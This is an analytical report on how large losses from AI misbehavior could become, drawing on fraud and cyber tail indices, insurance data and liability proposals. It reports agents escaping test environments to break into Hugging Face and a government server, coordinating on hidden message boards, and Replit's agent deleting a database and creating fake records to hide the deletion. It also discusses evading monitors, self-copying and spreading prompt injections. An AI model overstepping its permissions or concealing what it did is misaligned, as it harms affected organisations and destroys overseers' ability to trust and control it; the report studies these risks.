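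Nordhaus doubts that either condition holds in practice. If the harm from zero consumption were infinite, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Since nobody would do this, he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also argues that climate evidence from the distant past sets an upper bound, though a fairly high one, on how strongly temperatures respond. Two databases of past economic disasters also show a tail too thin for the theorem to apply. This last evidence is weaker because a historical record can miss the events that matter most.

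Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities. That leaves the two economists with less to disagree about than the theorem's name suggests, since both end up with a finite limit on harm. They still disagree about how much the answer depends on that limit.

Nordhaus suggests checking whether the best policy keeps changing as we consider rarer and rarer events. A planner writing a building code, for example, could start with earthquakes likely to occur once a century and then include rarer ones. For a truncated power law with an index of 1.5, the expected loss settles quickly as we include larger losses. With an index of 0.65, it more than doubles each time we include losses ten times as large, until we reach the ceiling. Nordhaus is right that the expected loss is finite, but below an index of 1 it depends heavily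 on the ceiling, which is uncertain, and this supports Weitzman's main concern.

A large expected loss does not by itself justify a particular precaution. Nordhaus points out that if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not affect which policy we choose. In the example with an index of 0.65 and a ceiling of $100 trillion, a precaution that prevents every loss below $100 billion, but none above it, would stop 1,799 out of 1,800 events but reduce the expected loss by only 9%. A precaution that only stops losses from growing past $100 billion would act in just 1 event in 1,800 but reduce the expected loss by 86%.

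## What is known about the size of losses from AI misbehavior

Estimates for fraud are based on lists of monetary losses. AI misbehavior has no comparable list, and no published study appears to have fitted a severity distribution or tail index to its losses. There are many records of AI incidents, but most count events without measuring losses, and they mix misbehavior with other kinds of harm.

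### What the records contain

The main sources of information are incident databases, lawsuits, insurance claims and developers' own disclosures. One of the best-known databases is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 567 of these involved malicious people and 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems. Most of the rest concerned discrimination, misinformation or privacy.

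The tracker grades the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm, including financial harm. The grades rank incidents but do not show how many times worse one was than another, and a tail index depends on those ratios. For example, if the top grade covered everything above $10 million, a loss of $20 million and a loss of $20 billion would get the same grade.

*RiskNet* (2026) is a much larger collection, with 54,386 incidents drawn from 264,776 news reports. It fits a power law with an exponent of 2.53 to the number of reports per incident, which measures publicity, not losses. A cheap but amusing failure can attract more articles than an expensive one that a company keeps quiet.

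Lawsuits do include sums of money, but these are the amounts plaintiffs claim. A database at George Washington University contains 411 distinct AI cases, including 173 about generative AI from 2023 to 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also cites a count of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, so the total depends heavily on which cases are counted. Some of the largest sums are in copyright cases about training data, which concern developers' choices rather than AI misbehavior.

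Insurance claims would be better evidence, because an insurer checks a loss before paying for it. But more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. A loss caused by an agent may therefore appear in an insurer's records as an ordinary cyber or professional liability claim. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* noted that separate claim histories for AI agents do not exist yet.

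A first estimate of the tail index would not need many cases. Given the Hill estimator's standard error, described earlier, an estimate of 0.65 would be significantly below 1 with about 14 independent losses above the threshold, while an estimate of 0.9 would need about 310. Reliable dollar amounts are in shorter supply than incidents. Even with reliable amounts, a lognormal curve might fit as well as a power law, as it does for the fraud survey.

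### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, tries to build an AI equivalent of traffic deaths per mile driven. It compares an index of incidents with an index of use, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index is the average of four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and volunteers
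- OpenAI's figures for content moderation, complaints under EU law and reports of child sexual abuse material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of the same material
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending counts twice, because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

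By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, which is growth of roughly 100% and 350% a year respectively. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one of the nine series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. The ratio also falls in 35 of the 36 versions that leave out two series. The exception leaves out media-reported incidents and lawsuits, so only company disclosures remain to measure incidents, and these have little data for 2023.

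These checks cannot correct a bias that affects most of the series, and the study acknowledges several. Companies have reasons to hide failures, and the media may lose interest in incidents as they become routine, so underreporting has probably grown. Company disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, because a developer that invests more in detection finds more violations. The study also has only three annual data points, and it calls its incident index a weak construct because the index adds together actual harms, attempts that developers blocked and unproven legal claims.

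The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about an eighth. By comparison, a fall of 80% over two years is equivalent to 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI could explain some of the difference, but one year of data from one company is not enough to tell.

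Cristian Trout, the study's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that also carried out the index analysis. The company benefits if readers believe that AI is reliable enough to insure and dangerous enough to need insurance, which are roughly the study's two findings. The study describes its data and their weaknesses in detail, so this interest is no reason to dismiss the figures, but an independent replication would be valuable.

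The bigger problem with using the index to measure AI misbehavior is that account bans and reports of abuse material mostly reflect what users did, and the lawsuits include copyright disputes. So the rate of AI misbehavior could have risen while the overall ratio fell.

### Whether the largest losses are rising

The study's evidence that the worst losses are growing is a series of examples: a chatbot's false refund policy in 2022, a 2025 lawsuit over tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, and wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

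A rising maximum does not by itself mean that incidents are becoming more severe. With more incidents, the largest one tends to be larger even if the severity distribution stays the same. Under a power law, multiplying the number of incidents by n multiplies the typical size of the largest by

n^(1/α).

If real incidents grew 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, as the index did, the largest loss would typically grow 3.8-fold with a tail index of 1 and almost eightfold with a tail index of 0.65. The increase in the study's examples is far greater, but they were chosen as illustrations and may not be the largest losses of their years.

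The two trends can also offset each other. With 80% fewer incidents per unit of use, the average loss per incident would have to rise about fivefold to keep the expected loss per unit of use the same. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a single very large event could raise the recorded average by that much.

### Separating misbehavior from error, misuse and software failure

The definition of misbehavior used so far could cover almost any AI failure if read loosely, so a narrower one is more useful for a comparison with fraud. An AI system misbehaves when it does something its instructions or permissions ruled out. It makes a plain error when it attempts its assigned task and gets it wrong. Misuse is a person using the system to cause harm, such as by running a scam. A software failure is a fault in ordinary code that does not result from an AI system's decision.

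| Case | Kind | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | Error | About C$800 |
| Google's AI search made false claims about Wolf River Electric | Error | Tens of millions of dollars, according to the company |
| Replit's coding agent deleted a database | Misbehavior | No published figure |
| CrowdStrike's faulty security update crashed computers worldwide | Software failure | $1.7 billion to tens of billions of dollars |

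Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger a wrong answer while doing its job of answering customers' questions, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results lost it contracts. If the allegation is true, the loss was large, but the system was still performing the task Google built it for.

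The case closest to fraud involved Replit's agent, which deleted a live database after its user had told it to stop making changes. It also created about 4,000 fake records, which the study describes as an attempt to cover up the deletion. The user later recovered the data, so the lasting damage was probably small.

Sorting the cases this way weakens the evidence that losses from misbehavior are rising, because the expensive examples are errors or allegedly harmful conversations, and the clearest example of misbehavior has no known dollar loss.

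Loss estimates can differ widely even for a well-known event such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts US losses from the outage in the tens of billions of dollars. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) use an estimate of $1.7 billion in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*.

Assigning a cause can be just as hard. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations have instead pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. A database that recorded these outages as AI misbehavior would wrongly include several large losses.

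### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

The most serious known cases of misbehavior came from developers' tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

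The agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed its role on July 21. It said customer data and services were unaffected. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that the agents had left each other unauthorized messages for months without anyone noticing.

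Nobody appears to have published a total cost for the incident, which would include investigating it, replacing credentials and securing servers. A court may eventually decide how much OpenAI owes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that a dozen states are suing the company, and that California's complaint of November 17 seeks civil penalties. But a penalty depends on the law and on OpenAI's conduct, so it could be much larger or smaller than the damage. The figure of "hundreds of billions of dollars" that often appears in coverage of the attack comes from a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about what a more capable group of agents could do.

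In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models gained access to real organizations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. These cases are harder to classify. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that in some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had left an internet connection open by mistake. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has caused unauthorized harm, but much of the fault lies with the people who set up the test.

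*OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reported at the end of September that an OpenAI agent had read nonpublic files on an internal Australian government server and written files to it. Australia had begun a forensic investigation, and the extent of the damage was still unknown.

Google's models have been involved too, although another organization ran them in the best-documented case. On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research group, for administrator credentials and confidential test results. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours. The agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, a research company that had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs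 says they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

Other agents have caused smaller problems in everyday use. Meta's Muse read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Over five days, NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, counted 31 attempts by two of xAI's Grok Bot agents to access its employees' accounts. The agents obtained no data.

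A few studies give some idea of how often AI agents misbehave. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. METR reviewed 44 cases of agents acting against their users' wishes. According to Эксперт's *Топ-5 киберугроз*, agents in 25 of them both exceeded their authority and concealed it, as a fraudster would. METR was examining known cases, so this is not the share of all misbehavior that involves concealment.

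None of this is enough yet to estimate the distribution of loss sizes. Counting unpublished losses as zero would make the tail look too thin. Excluding those cases would leave mostly incidents costly enough for someone to sue or file a claim, so the typical loss would look too large.

### Tail indices for other technologies

Without loss data for AI, an analyst could use a tail index that researchers have already estimated for another technology. Chen and Wang list several, and two other studies of cyber losses give different values.

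| Losses | Tail index | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | Money |
| Cyber events with several victims | 0.74 | Number of victims |
| Cyber complaints to French police | 1.02–1.24 | Money |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6–0.7 | Money |
| IT cost overruns | 1 or below in some cases | Spending above budget |
| Detected accounting fraud | 0.65 | Misstatement relative to assets |

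Chen and Wang chose cyber losses, nuclear accidents and fraud, which all have values near 0.65, to illustrate infinite-mean models. Because they selected these examples for their heavy tails, we can't use them to infer a general rule for complex systems or to estimate how heavy the tail of a new technology is likely to be.

Cyber losses seem the closest match to losses from AI misbehavior, since most of the serious AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins. Henderson and colleagues used an AI model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into more than 150 events, each with at least two victims. Events with ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times rarer, which corresponds to a power law with a tail index of 0.74. A lognormal curve fitted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

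An index for victims is not necessarily the index for money. If the loss from an event is proportional to the number of victims raised to the power b, the index for money is

0.74 / b.

If every victim adds the same loss on average, b is 1 and the index stays at 0.74. If each additional victim tends to lose less, b is below 1 and the index is higher. At a b of 0.8 the index is about 0.93, and at any b below 0.74 the mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, so a b below 1 is plausible, but they do not measure b.

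Extrapolating far beyond the data adds more uncertainty. The largest event in the study's data was the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The study estimates that an event 100 times as large, which it equates to a loss of about $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate across resampled data sets was 621 years, about three times the estimate.

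*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) studies 60,985 losses that people and businesses reported to the French gendarmerie. Its preferred method gives a tail index of 1.24, and it concludes that the mean loss is most probably finite. Two standard methods, applied to losses above the same threshold of about €10,000, give 1.04 and 1.02. In a simple Pareto distribution, the mean loss would be about 5 times the threshold for the 1.24 estimate, 26 times for the 1.04 estimate and 59 times for the 1.02 estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.04 estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.8, so it includes values below 1, for which the mean is infinite.

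The complaints also come mostly from individuals and small businesses outside the big cities, whereas the studies behind the range of 0.6 to 0.7 use losses from an operational risk database. Cyber risk has no single tail index to apply to AI. If an event's losses already exceed $1 million, the chance that they exceed $1 billion is 1 in 90 with an index of 0.65 and 1 in 5,200 with an index of 1.24.

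### Why a borrowed index is a guess

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a formal way to borrow. An analyst starts with a known distribution for a similar system without AI, such as a warehouse robot, and adds a small probability ε (epsilon) of an extreme failure. The combined distribution is

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_known(t) + ε F_extreme(t),

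where each F gives the probability of an outcome no larger than t. The extreme part is a heavy-tailed curve, such as a generalized Pareto curve with a shape parameter ξ (xi), which equals 1/α. Experts choose ε and ξ by judgment and revise them as data arrive.

When the extreme part is a generalized Pareto curve with scale β (beta), it adds

εβ / (1 − ξ)

to the expected loss, provided that ξ is below 1. Suppose that β is $10 million and one failure in 1,000 is extreme. The addition is then $20,000 per failure if the experts choose a ξ of 0.5, $50,000 if they choose 0.8, and $200,000 if they choose 0.95. At 1 it is infinite. Ordinary failures would say almost nothing about which value is right, so the experts' opinion would largely determine the answer.

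A better reason to use a tail index from another kind of loss would be evidence that AI losses arise in the same way. In the growth model for fraud, the tail index is the rate of discovery divided by the rate of growth. Nobody has measured either rate for harm from AI agents. The Hugging Face attack involved months of undetected communication and three days of intrusion. One case is not enough to estimate a discovery rate, and estimating a growth rate would require a series of losses over time.

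Both rates may also be changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so even a good index for 2025 losses would be based on agents far less capable than those in use when it was published.

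## Whether the limits on fraud hold for AI systems

There is no measured tail index for AI losses, so the best remaining evidence about very large losses is whether anything would stop them. Time, reach, spread and dependence limit the harm from a fraud, while bankruptcy limits only what the company pays. Each of these limits applies to AI systems to some degree. Spread is probably the weakest, because copies of one AI model have much more in common than dishonest managers at different companies do.

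### Time

In the growth model for fraud, the tail index α is the doubling time of the harm divided by the time in which half of all cases are discovered. Both times are measured in months for fraud, but either could be hours or minutes for AI systems. Whether α is above or below 1 depends on which time is shorter.

| Harm doubles every | Half of cases caught within | Tail index α | Cases that grow a thousandfold |
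|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3 days | 0.014 | 91% |
| Day | 3 days | 0.33 | 1 in 10 |
| Hour | 1 hour | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hour | 10 minutes | 6 | practically none |

In the first row, a harm of $1 million would reach $100 billion in about 17 hours, and 85% of cases would get that far before anyone discovered them. Most cases would reach the ceiling, so only the ceiling matters. In the last row, only one case in a million would grow even tenfold.

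There is a good argument that AI systems belong near the bottom of the table. Everything an agent does passes through computers that can record it, and software can check those records as fast as the agent acts. An auditor, by comparison, looks at a company's books a few times a year.

The opposing argument is that monitoring works only if the monitor recognizes harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that agents often fail silently. Instead of crashing, an agent may keep giving plausible but wrong answers. An agent that hides its actions is even harder to catch, and a few such agents are enough to change the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose harm doubles every hour and monitoring catches ordinary cases quickly, half of those remaining every ten minutes, but one case in 1,000 evades it, and catching half of these takes three days. About one case in 1,100 would then grow a thousandfold,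 and nearly all of those would grow another hundredfold.

The little evidence available suggests that detection takes days. OpenAI noticed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face six days after it had ended. That is only one case, and developers have presumably tightened their monitoring since.

Discovering a problem is also different from stopping it. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but the eighth still contained an old, unused function, which the new settings switched on by accident. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the stock market and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million a few days later.

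Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know what. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute to an ordinary software failure, but those losses did not cause further losses. Speed makes losses of this kind, like those from steady theft by an employee, larger without giving them a heavy tail.

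A delay between discovery and a complete stop has a similar effect. If harm doubles every hour and shutting the system down always takes ten hours, every loss is about 1,000 times larger than it was at discovery, but the tail index stays the same.

Harm from AI could grow in proportion to the harm already done if agents copied themselves, took over computers and used them to attack others, or passed on harmful instructions. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) that spread from one agent to the next. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, these remain demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

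### Reach

A fraudster can take only what the company holds or can borrow. An AI agent's reach depends on what its operator lets it do, so in principle the operator can set a similar limit in advance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task and limiting its "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Operators can do this without knowing which capabilities or tendencies make a system dangerous, which researchers do not yet understand well.

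Restricting actions that nobody can undo may be the most useful limit. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* scores each action an agent takes on five features, including how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, and how uncertain its result is. Irreversibility multiplies the other four, so an agent that only reads files scores zero. Leaving out irreversibility changed the ranking of risks more than leaving out any other feature.

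The study then tested controls that pause an agent for review, or confine it to a sandbox, when the expected saving exceeds the cost. On records of 1,000 real coding sessions, these controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Accurate insurance premiums did not reduce that loss, because they only change who pays for it.

The 72% is a modelled figure, because the study assigned dollar losses using its own rules rather than insurance claims. The score also predicts failure only weakly. Given one failed session and one successful one, it would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study applies its method only to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, and treats unrestricted general-purpose agents as uninsurable.

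Operators may voluntarily give up limits on an AI agent's reach, because an agent with more access does more useful work. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to bring AI into defense, government and critical infrastructure. They add that a very capable system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more access, much as Leeson persuaded his head office to keep sending cash.

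An agent may also get around its permissions by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an agent that broke into Lilli, an internal AI platform that more than 40,000 people use at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions that govern Lilli's behavior. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

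The same ability helps defenders. With access to Mythos, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that how this ability affects the balance between attack and defense is an open empirical question. If defenders find most flaws first, permissions will limit AI systems more reliably than they do now.

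Spending caps are easier to enforce, but they limit spending rather than harm. An agent can delete a database or shut down a pumping station without spending anything. A cap also applies to one agent at a time, so a million agents with a limit of $10,000 each can together spend $10 billion.

### Spread

One flaw in a shared model could be enough to make a thousand AI agents misbehave on the same day, whereas simultaneous fraud at a thousand companies would require dishonest managers at each one.

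Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on any given day, so that an average of ten misbehave per day. If the causes are independent, around ten copies misbehave every day, and the company soon learns to deal with them. If the cause is shared, none misbehave on most days, but about once every three years all 10,000 misbehave together.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. The study gives a mild example of how this concentration can spread a fault. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that it had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and withdrew the change a week later. Until then, everyone who used the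 updated model had the same faulty version.

For an insurer, this is accumulation, and selling more policies does not help. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for how unpredictable the average claim remains when a shared failure occurs with probability q. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation of the average claim approaches

√(q(1 − q)) × (S − N),

where N is the average claim in a normal year and S is the average claim in a year with a shared failure. If N is $1,000, S is $100,000 and q is 1%, the expected claim is about $2,000 per policy. The standard deviation never falls below about $9,850, which is five times as much, however many policies the insurer sells.

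*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that the only threat that poses a truly new problem for insurers is reliance on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. The comparison is based on what insurers say publicly, which can differ from what a policy would pay. But insurers have little reason to exaggerate their difficulty with a risk they could sell cover for.

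Some things do reduce the danger of a shared failure. Each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to do damage than a toxic building material does.

Backups work best against outages. A company switches to its backup when the main model stops responding, but it has no reason to switch when an agent is doing harm unnoticed. Some weaknesses are also shared across providers. Researchers have found flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat the safeguards of many different models.

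### What past cyber failures say about spread

Ordinary software already has this problem. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

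CrowdStrike found the fault quickly, but the time limit gave little protection because the harm was large from the start. The growth model assumes that harm starts small. With a tail index of 3, which is a fairly thin tail, a harm that starts at $1 million has a one in a trillion chance of exceeding $10 billion. If it starts at $1 billion, the chance is one in 1,000.

The outage was also an unusually harmless kind of shared failure, because a crashed computer does nothing further. AI agents with a shared flaw could all keep taking harmful actions until people found and stopped them.

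In the September 2026 paper that gave the index of 0.74, Henderson and colleagues also estimated how often to expect cyber events at least as large as the MOVEit breach. They assumed that the breach cost $2 billion and that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. The last column of the table multiplies each loss by its frequency.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Loss | Average time between events at least this large | Loss × frequency |
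|---|---|---|---|
| Same | $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion a year |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion a year |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion a year |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion a year |

Henderson and colleagues argue that a $200 billion cyber loss every two centuries should be manageable, because insurers survived five natural disasters in the past 20 years that each cost more than $100 billion. That is a fair point about $200 billion losses, but the last column keeps rising, so if the power law holds for larger losses, most of the expected loss comes from events far larger than that. We can't tell from the data whether it does. A power law that drops off at large sizes fitted slightly better than a pure one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

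There are reasons to expect a drop-off. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies not yet infected heard about it and switched off their computers by hand. Henderson and colleagues compare this to people avoiding one another in an epidemic, which slows the disease. Cyber catastrophes have also not grown with the world's use of computers. In the list of 24 catastrophes the paper draws on, the years 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of the total cost.

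This is the best evidence that spread would be limited for AI too, since almost everything that connects AI agents also connected the computers in that list. However, NotPetya could not respond when people switched off their machines, whereas a capable agent with a reason to continue might hide or copy itself elsewhere first.

### Dependence

Fraudsters need their company to stay in business, and AI agents similarly need computing power, which is expensive and usually under someone else's control. A provider can close the account an agent uses, or a cloud company can switch off its server.

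An AI agent that tried to spread would be easier to notice because it would need more computing power. Suppose each copy uses $10 of computing an hour and the number of copies doubles every day. After 20 days there would be about a million copies, using $250 million of computing a day. Whoever supplied the chips and electricity would almost certainly want to be paid. This makes the most extreme losses less likely, as the risk of collapse does in fraud.

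The need to pay for computing power limits only harm that takes many copies of an agent or a lot of time. An agent could help release a dangerous virus on a small budget, and switching the agent off afterwards would not stop the virus. Agents can also use computing power without paying for it, as those that broke into Hugging Face did by running code on its servers.

Bankruptcy is a much weaker limit for AI than for fraud, because a developer's models still exist after it fails. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. The weights would probably be one of the bankrupt developer's most valuable assets, so an administrator raising money for creditors would have a reason to sell them. If the developer had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them could keep using their copies.

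Friedman points out that a failed developer's staff and assets could go to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. He suggests that keeping the developer in business might sometimes be safer, particularly if it is close to an important safety advance. A sudden failure would also hurt the many companies that depend on its models. A government might therefore hesitate to close a developer, as regulators once hesitated to close insolvent savings institutions.

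If an AI system had goals that it needed its developer's help to pursue, it would have a reason not to ruin the developer, just as a fraudster has a reason not to ruin the company they depend on. That reason would disappear if the system expected to be shut down anyway or found another source of computing power.

### Who pays

The four limits discussed so far don't depend on how much the developer can pay in damages, but its incentive to maintain them does. A developer that is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm a catastrophe would cause, will tend to spend too little on preventing one.

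Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, distinguishes two kinds of harm that ordinary damages miss. Uninsurable harm is too large for an AI developer or its insurer to pay for. Non-compensable harm, such as a victim's loss of their own life, can't be made good with money. In a forthcoming article in the *Oregon Law Review*, he proposes making developers pay for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes.

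For example, suppose a developer's careless release has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, the harm it can't pay for has an expected cost of $990 million. If only the smaller accident happens, a court could make up for this by adding $9.9 billion in punitive damages, because a 10% chance of paying $9.9 billion also has an expected cost of $990 million. The developer would then have the right incentive even if the catastrophe never occurs.

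But a judge or jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, the damages would be $99 billion and could bankrupt the developer. Large and unpredictable awards also make insurance harder to sell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Weil co-wrote, notes that some scholars would limit or ban punitive damages for this reason.

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating the risks of their own models, because what they find and disclose may become evidence for future plaintiffs. In the growth model, this lowers the rate of discovery and makes the tail heavier. He still defends liability for negligence, but concludes that governments or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' precautions in advance.

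*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Cristian Trout and others, uses nuclear power as a model. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, all nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The table applies layers of the same size to AI. The last row uses an estimate, cited by Friedman, of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

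| Total harm | Private insurers | All developers together | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $13 billion | $36.5 billion |
| $16 trillion | $500 million | $13 billion | almost all of it |

This arrangement limits payment, but it can also reduce harm if those who pay inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect plants and share information about incidents. They also formed a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, which gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents such as partial core melts then declined sharply. Trout and his co-authors suggest a similar mutual for AI developers. The nuclear case is encouraging, but it may be an imperfect guide to AI because a meltdown at one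 plant does not cause meltdowns at the others.

Friedman's proposal also makes competitors pay, but has no fixed upper layer. If a developer couldn't fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. This would give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

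One objection is that developers would take more risks if others had to pay for the losses. Friedman replies that the others would pay only after the responsible developer had used up its own money. He considers this the cleanest solution, though he worries about letting developers fail. He also argues that developers already take risks at other people's expense, and that competitors are better placed than the public to object.

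The larger weakness is that the industry has limited money and could lose it when victims need it. If five developers could pay $200 billion each, they would cover $1 trillion, or about 6% of a $16 trillion loss. A catastrophe would also probably reduce the value of every AI company, leaving them able to pay even less.

Private insurance runs out much sooner, at losses of about $50 billion according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper predicts that insurers will offer limited cover for smaller catastrophes, such as another CrowdStrike outage, and almost none for larger ones, including loss of control and AI-assisted bioterrorism. Insurers currently limit their cover for AI to tens of millions of dollars, far below $50 billion, and exclude large failures at model providers.

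Harm can continue well past the $50 billion line where insurers stop paying. The share of expected harm above that line depends on the tail index. If losses range from $1 million to $100 trillion, events above $50 billion make up about 93% of the expected loss with an index of 0.65, but only 6% with an index of 1.24. Both values come from studies of other kinds of losses, so we don't know whether private insurance would cover most of the risk from AI systems or hardly any.

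### The ceiling when institutions are harmed

Stix and colleagues offer a way to describe how far a failure could go. They divide loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt):

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
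- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A deviation is like a fraud that the limits stop early. Bounded loss of control is like one they stop late, as the need for cash did at Barings. Strict loss of control is like a fraud they never stop. No actual fraud comes close to that, because courts, banks and competitors remain to deal with the aftermath.

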